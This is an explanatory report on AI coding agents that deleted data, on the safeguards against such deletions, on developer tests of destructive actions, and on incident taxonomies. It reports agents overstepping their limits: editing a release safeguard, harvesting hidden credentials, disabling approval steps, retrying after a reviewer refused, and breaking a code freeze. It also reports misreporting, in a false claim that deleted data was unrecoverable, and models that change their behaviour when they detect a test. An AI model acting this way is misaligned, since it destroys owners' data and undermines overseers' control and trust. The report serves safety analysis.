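In July 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted personal files and a production database. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks network access and limits changes to the folder the user is working in. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a commentator's blog post, points out that all the reported deletions happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox. OpenAI explained that the model sometimes tried to make HOME, the name commands use for the user's personal folder, refer to a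 temporary folder, and then deleted the real one by mistake. The sandbox would have blocked that deletion but would not have protected files inside the project. OpenAI responded with new instructions, stricter automatic checks on deletion commands and further training.

Permissions limit an agent only if it can't change or bypass the software that enforces them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a safeguard allowed releases to production only from the main version of the code. Astra had write access to the release script and edited it to add an exception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

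### Separate systems

If an agent works on a test copy and cannot reach the live system, a mistaken deletion destroys only the copy. Replit began separating development and live databases by default after its agent deleted Lemkin's data, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported. After a developer publishes an app, Replit's editor stays connected to the development database, so later changes made in the editor do not directly alter live data.

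Keeping development and production data separate means maintaining two databases whose contents drift apart. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user accepted the reasons for the separation but found it "a little annoying" during active development. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would again let an agent damage live data. According to Replit's documentation, some published apps still use a shared development database.

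### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Separating environments did not protect PocketOS, because the agent found a token that worked in both. A narrower credential limits which systems an agent can reach, what it can do there and for how long. Railway's recommended connection for agents asks the user to choose which projects the agent may manage, offers a fixed set of tools and issues short-lived tokens that are not stored in a file. An agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, although Abdelwahab writes that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

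Narrow credentials take time to set up, and work stops when one expires or lacks a needed permission. A frustrated user may then grant full access, or the agent may look for another way to get access. When a remote job at OpenAI could not read its cloud files, GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden credential stores on the user's computer and copied access tokens to the remote machine. A narrow token therefore offers little protection if the agent can find a broader one. Astra received fewer warnings for misbehaviour overall than Sol, but more for searching for credentials.

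### Preview before execution

A preview shows the effects of a change before it happens. Replit now flags database changes that could remove data and lets developers test their app on an updated copy of the live database before they publish. Railway collects changes into a list, and the user can discard any of them before they take effect. Both approaches take time, and Replit's test also needs a second copy of the data.

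An agent can bypass a preview. Railway already had a list of changes to review when the agent at PocketOS sent a deletion straight to the API. A preview can also fail by showing a command without its consequences. A warning that 22 tables are about to be deleted is much easier to understand than `prisma migrate diff`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 207 incidents and exploits, concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a command will do to files.

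### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the system hides the data at once but keeps it for a fixed period. In October 2025, Replit's head of developer relations announced that the company would keep deleted databases for seven days, during which its support team could restore them (Palmer, 2025). Railway extended its 48-hour delay to volumes deleted through the API so that an "overeager agent" could not erase data with a single request (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). It also delayed deletion of the backups.

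Delaying deletion uses storage and keeps data that someone may have good reason to erase quickly. It also fails if nobody notices the loss in time. For example, a 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday afternoon ends before most offices reopen.

A deletion delay also may not cover every deletion. Abdelwahab wrote in April 2026 that all deletions on Railway now had the delay. In June, a customer reported in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026) that they had deleted a live project from the command line while trying to remove empty duplicates. Support replied that deletions from the command line or through the API were immediate and permanent, and that only the dashboard had the 48-hour window. The April change may have covered volumes but not whole projects.

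The delay also doesn't apply to a command that runs inside a database and leaves its volume in place. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data this way asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. Railway answered that the cases were very different, because it keeps a snapshot when someone deletes a volume. Delayed deletion doesn't help with overwritten files either. Overwriting was more common than deletion in the analysis of 207 cases, at 44% against 39%.

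### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup protects against deletion and overwriting if the agent's credentials cannot alter it. Railway's off-site copies met this condition, but the customer's own backups disappeared from view along with the volume.

More frequent backups reduce how much data a deletion can permanently destroy, but they cost more. With one backup a day, a deletion at a random moment destroys an average of 12 hours of changes. Replit also offers point-in-time recovery, which keeps a history of changes so that users can restore a database to a chosen moment. According to Replit, this needs more storage as the history gets longer and more data changes. Restoring a backup is also risky because it replaces the current data, so Replit makes the user type "restore" first.

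Backups are often missing or too old. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that made clear whether the data could be recovered, 23% described a total loss and another 17% a partial one, such as the loss of work that nobody had yet saved to Git.

### Human approval

Software can pause an agent before an irreversible command until a person approves it. Reviewing these requests takes a person's attention, and the agent may sit idle while it waits. OpenAI also tests for agents that needlessly ask for permission when the task is already clear.

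Approving an agent's requests easily becomes a habit. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is dangerous, its user will see a dangerous one about once every 100 working days, and by then may be clicking "yes" without reading. Asking only about irreversible commands would make each request more noticeable. Having to type the name of the database would make it harder to approve a command without thinking, but neither measure helps a user who doesn't understand the command.

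Codex can have a second model review commands that would run outside the sandbox. OpenAI tested what agents do after this reviewer refuses a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. But in another simulation, Astra set up a helper to fix and merge code every hour and, without asking, switched off approval for the helper's individual actions. An approval step is much safer if the agent cannot change the approval settings.

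### Which measures would have worked

The table applies the six measures to four of the deletions described earlier. The excess credential is the PocketOS token, the wrong path is the one that led to a whole drive being wiped, the wrong environment is the live database that Prisma treated as disposable, and the ignored freeze is the one in Lemkin's case.

| Measure | Excess credential | Wrong path | Wrong environment | Ignored freeze |
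|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | no | no | yes | yes |
| Narrow credentials or a sandbox | yes | yes | yes | yes, if read-only |
| Preview | if the agent can't avoid it | if it lists the files | if it names the database | if someone must accept it |
| Delayed deletion | yes | no | no | no |
| Separate backups | data recoverable | data recoverable | data recoverable | data recoverable |
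| Human approval | if the user spots the target | if the user spots the path | if the user spots the address | yes, by refusing every change |

Limited permissions are the only measure that could have prevented all four incidents without relying on someone to notice an error. Backups would not have prevented any of them, but they can restore data even after a mistake that nobody foresaw.

### How developers test for destructive actions

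OpenAI created its main test for data destruction after finding that Codex models were more likely to destroy data when they came across a user's edits. The test adds such edits while the agent is working and checks whether the agent preserves them. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder test, in which agents must undo their own changes after a long session without altering the user's work. Scores range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

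| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Preserved user's work in long sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the first test and very badly on the second, so a good score for avoiding conflicts is weak evidence that a model cleans up safely. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on the first test, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 when it was measured again. Both scored 0.44 when a run also had to complete the task correctly. The drop from 0.88 to 0.83 may be partly because OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary prompts and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them.

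The Astra card also reports a test in simulated workplace applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but there was always a safe way to finish. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. When OpenAI added a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 0.0% for all four models tested. That policy is only an instruction, so instructions can clearly reduce the danger, though they cannot rule it out.

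According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model the company had released but also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, partly because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. The main concern was that it would take dangerous, destructive or deceptive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. A companion page, *Claude Code*, describes a test based on real sessions in which a model had deleted files or stopped jobs without permission. Anthropic cut each session off just before the destructive act and had models continue from there.

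Independent researchers have built tests of whether agents cause damage when given harmless requests. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures actions beyond what the user authorised. It notes that an agent can destroy production credentials and still get full marks on an ordinary coding test. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) marks a run as a failure if any original file disappears without a request. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses vague requests such as "prepare the directory for a clean run" and excludes any that explicitly ask for the destructive result.

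### What the tests leave out

A model that scores zero may still sometimes delete things it shouldn't. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at a 95% confidence level. Over a million similar tasks, that would be about 3,000 failures. Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate an earlier incident involving OpenAI's models, wrote that he was not encouraged when specific kinds of misbehaviour fell from a high rate to about zero.

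Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with two models, Sol and Astra, and counted serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol received 73 flags and Astra 34. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but Astra still had fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded those runs.

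Most importantly, these tests measure the model, not the customer's set-up, so even a model with a perfect score could be running in a set-up with a forgotten token or a backup stored on the same disk as the original.

### Counting the damage

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security firm Cyera counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if customers worry about such damage.

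Independent researchers have found cases on a similar scale, but their collections count different things. The 207 cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* include exploits and leaked secrets as well as lost files. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) graded problems that users of coding agents had reported on GitHub and found data loss in 31.1% of them. In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 that did not work. *The Agent Incident Registry*, whose project page is on another security vendor's site, holds 487 records and separates actual harm from demonstrations by researchers. The same event may appear in several of these collections, so adding their counts would not give a reliable total.

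## How the kinds of failure differ

Counts of AI failures are hard to compare partly because one event can belong to several kinds. The table compares six kinds of failure, using the cases and tests described earlier.

| | Invented references | Other false statements | Rants and threats | Confirmed delusions | Encouragement of self-harm | Deleted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text or action | text | text | text, unless an agent publishes it | text | text | action |
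| The user's part | asks for sources and does not check them | usually asks an ordinary question | anything from none to deliberate provocation | often brings up the belief | often mentions suicidal thoughts | gives the agent a task and access |
| Who can notice | anyone who looks up the work | the person described, or someone with the right records | the user, at once | family, friends or a second adviser | family, friends or a detection system | the data's owner, usually afterwards |
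| Time to step in | until someone relies on the reference | until someone relies on the statement | none before the first hostile message | weeks or months | minutes to months | often seconds |
| Who suffers | clients, courts, readers | customers, people described | the user or a named target | the user, sometimes people nearby | the user and their family | the owner and its customers |
| Can anyone undo it? | mostly, with a correction | partly, since the statement can return | the text, but not the shock | often, once the belief fades | not a death | yes, with a usable backup |
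| Who has answered for it | lawyers; Deloitte, with a partial refund | Air Canada; Google, under an interim injunction | no court ruling; companies changed their products | no court ruling yet | no verdict yet; one settlement over Character.AI | no court ruling; Replit and Railway changed their products |

### Speed, judgement and blame

The fastest failures are often the easiest to notice. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and the company's founder knew about it within minutes. A failure that fast calls for limits set in advance, such as a credential that cannot delete anything. Slower failures give other people time to help, if they find out about them. Allan Brooks's false belief lasted about three weeks, but he kept asking the same chatbot whether it was true.

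Delusions and suicidal crises also impair the judgement of the person best placed to notice the problem. A lawyer who receives an invented case can still look it up, but a user who believes that ChatGPT has confirmed a great discovery may take a friend's doubts as a sign that the friend does not understand.

General knowledge about AI is of limited help in recognising its failures. Someone who knows that chatbots invent references may still not recognise an invented one. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures that show in the output, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of those that begin with developers' choices, such as how they collect data. Training that rewards flattery is also a developer's choice that users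 cannot see.

Failures in text can be as serious as failures in action. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. But nobody can reverse a death that follows a conversation, and Railway restored PocketOS's data within days. The researchers themselves rate fabricated citations in a medical report as "critical" and the deletion of active files as "high", one level lower. These ratings are their judgements of how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse or detect it, and how independently the agent acted.

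Courts have acted most readily where a legal duty already existed. Lawyers are responsible for the contents of the briefs they sign, and airlines are responsible for the information on their websites. Few comparable rules make anyone responsible for stopping a chatbot from agreeing with a user's delusion, so lawsuits over such cases depend on newer arguments about defective products and on proof of what caused the harm.

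### The study of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents by what went wrong in the interaction between people and an AI system. They searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for 98 agent products, for the databases' "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the linked sources and dropped 255, of which 135 did not involve an agent by their broad definition, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 did not arise in the interaction between a system and the people who used or encountered it.

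To see what the search had missed, the researchers checked 280 of the other 2,775 entries and found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing categories. At that rate, the search may have missed about 230 incidents in the two databases, roughly a quarter of the relevant cases.

The researchers took their stages from guidelines for human-AI interaction published in 2019, but derived the failure modes from the incidents. Two of them described what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen cases, and the team grouped similar descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They rated a system's autonomy as low if a person took part in each of its contributions, and high if it took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. The same two researchers then coded 139 incidents independently. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was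 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the modes.

Autonomy was low in 453 incidents and high in 242. One incident could involve several modes, and the average was 1.6.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information comes from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
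| During interaction | Limited visibility: users can't see what the system is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control: users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation: it does more than users understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 114 | 38 |
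| When wrong | No timely intervention: people see the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| When wrong | Failed intervention: someone tries to stop it or hand over to a person, without success | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair: people can't reverse or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift: it moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextended authority: permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
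| Over time | Unhealthy dependency: users rely on it for support, judgement or skills they once had | 49 | 5 |

All twelve modes occurred at both levels, but in different forms. Failed interventions are one example. Replika, a companion chatbot, kept making sexual advances after users rejected them, but users could close the app. Summer Yue's agent kept running despite her messages telling it to stop, and it had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

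Undetected failures also spread further at high autonomy. The false references in Deloitte's review stayed in one document until a reader noticed them. But a coding agent from Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps went online with the flaw. At high autonomy, dependency changed from emotional attachment to misplaced trust in automation. One of the five high-autonomy cases involved a Tesla driver who died in a crash after using Autopilot for 37 minutes, with his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

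### Does deployment matter more than the model?

Wang and colleagues argue that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how the system is deployed. In their introduction, they say it depends "not only" on the model, but in their conclusion they make the stronger claim that the deployment decides it "rather than the model".

The milder claim is almost certainly right, partly because it follows from the definitions. If an agent never pauses, nobody can approve its steps in advance, whichever model it uses. The researchers also excluded failures that did not arise in interaction, and they defined many of the modes by what users could see or do. With a different selection of failures, the model might have seemed to matter more.

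Testing the stronger claim would require comparing the same model on the same task under different set-ups. Wang and colleagues proposed such a test but did not run it. The incidents cannot replace it, because they date from 2016 to 2026 and most of those with high autonomy happened in the later years. Better models, newer products or changes in what journalists report could explain some of the differences. All twelve modes appear at both levels of autonomy, but this is also weak evidence about agents. Nearly two thirds of the incidents had low autonomy, so the modes were likely to fit those cases, and the researchers call the result a property of their taxonomy.

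Press reports can also be wrong about what people were able to do. Wang and colleagues cite PocketOS's deleted backups as an example of an action that removed what was needed to undo it, but Railway recovered the data three days later. They also describe Kevin Roose's whole two-hour conversation with Bing's chatbot as an attempt to return to search, but he tried to do that only in the later part. Both mistakes concern control and reversal, which are central to their argument.

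A simple formula helps to separate the influence of the model from that of the set-up:

expected harm = chance of a harmful output × chance that it takes effect × size of the loss

A read-only credential prevents an AI agent from deleting data, while a more careful model is only less likely to try. For data deletion, how the agent is set up can therefore matter more than any likely improvement in the model.

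A harmful reply to a suicidal user takes effect as soon as the user reads it. Unless a filter blocks the reply, the risk depends mostly on how likely the model is to produce it. Models differed greatly in Moore and colleagues' tests on delusions. The set-up also matters for text replies, as Cantor and colleagues got more direct answers to dangerous questions about suicide through developer interfaces than on companies' own websites.

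### Sorting by cause, harm or response

Other researchers have grouped failures by what caused them, what harm they did or how people responded.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, traced 499 incidents to 14 causes in the design, development, release or use of a system. Malicious use, often involving deepfakes, was the most common cause, with 198 occurrences, compared with 56 for hallucination. They attributed false material in court to both hallucination and improper use, because the harm required a false output and a lawyer who did not check it. Sorting by cause therefore shows that either a better model or a more careful lawyer could have prevented the harm.

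Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who had not chosen to interact with the AI, but an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that the vast majority harmed the direct user. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences between generative and older AI. The methods could also explain some of the gap, since a language model classified the 639 incidents and people classified the 499.

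Causes and outcomes are both hard to establish from news reports. When it was unclear whether anyone had come to harm, the coders assumed that someone had. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, the coders treated the decision as a mistake. None of the study's 14 causes specifically covers an agent that exceeds its authority, which is understandable because the study came out two months before Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data.

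Sorting failures by harm can include people whose experiences never reach the press. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts about harm from AI among 5.7 million on Reddit. The model then built 12 categories and 47 narrower ones from those posts. Everyday frustration appeared in 45% of them. About 8,500 expressed grief over a companion chatbot that a company had changed or withdrawn, a harm the researchers did not find in any expert classification they reviewed.

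The grief posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. In Moore and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o endorsed delusions far more often than GPT-5.4 did. Replacing a model can therefore protect some users and distress others, and a database of dramatic incidents would probably record only the endorsement of delusions.

The Reddit scheme also puts encouragement of suicide and reinforcement of delusions into one narrow category, with 5,393 posts, and has no category for hostile outbursts. It groups agents that delete files with agents stuck in endless loops. Some harms may go unreported, because people who have died cannot post and someone with a delusion may not see the chatbot's agreement as harmful. In a sample of 50 posts that the model had selected, only about 35 concerned harm from AI.

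The response to a failure shows most clearly who bears the consequences. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in three incident databases. They used a language model to sort the responses in 6,893 of these articles into 32 types, from investigations to denials. Legal or regulatory action appeared in 33.5% to 44.6% of the 6,893 articles, depending on the database, and denial or avoidance in 3.3% to 4.4%.

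In all five records on invented court cases, the researchers found court action but no mention of a restriction on the AI tool. A lawyer in Utah had to pay the other side's legal fees, refund the client and donate $1,000 to a legal charity. The firm dismissed the law clerk who had prepared the filing. Two firms in California had to pay $31,000. The records on the death of a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT include a lawsuit and promises of better safeguards, but no ruling.

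Public responses are a poor guide to what reduces harm. Companies rarely announce internal fixes, refusals to respond seldom make the news, and early articles miss later judgments. An article can also cover several events. For example, one record about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of killing two of his sons was labeled as involving a restriction on an AI system, but the restriction was Apple's suspension of its news summaries, which the article also mentioned.

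### Three mixed cases

Gemini's message to a student in Michigan was a rant that encouraged self-harm. Under Rowe and colleagues' scheme, it would probably count as self-harm, which conveys the danger but could suggest the wrong safeguard. The student was asking homework questions about elderly care, so a system that checks users' messages for signs of suicidal thoughts would probably have found none. A filter on Gemini's own output could have caught the message. For prevention, the case therefore belongs with the rants, even though it could have led to self-harm.

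The attack on Scott Shambaugh was both text and action, because the agent wrote a hostile post and published it. Wang and colleagues classify it as a boundary violation at high autonomy, since the agent's task was to contribute code and it instead attacked a volunteer's reputation. That fits the operator's account. If the operator secretly ordered the attack, which Shambaugh considers less likely, the agent did what its user wanted, and the attack would be malicious use under Li and colleagues' scheme. Perhaps only the operator knows which happened. The invented quotations that Ars Technica later published should be classified separately, because they involved a different system and a different user.

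Replit's agent broke a freeze, deleted data and then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore it. Wang and colleagues use the case to illustrate insufficient control, which describes the broken freeze well. But the deletion and the false statement differ in almost every row of the comparison table. For example, Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it happened, but he had days to check the statement. Tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion but not the false statement, so an incident database should record both.

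In a further kind of failure, agents entered outside organisations' systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four of these incidents between July and September, and Meta and Google confirmed others involving their own models. The affected organisations had not given the agents a task or access, so these incidents do not fit the column on deleted data, although they also involved agents taking actions.
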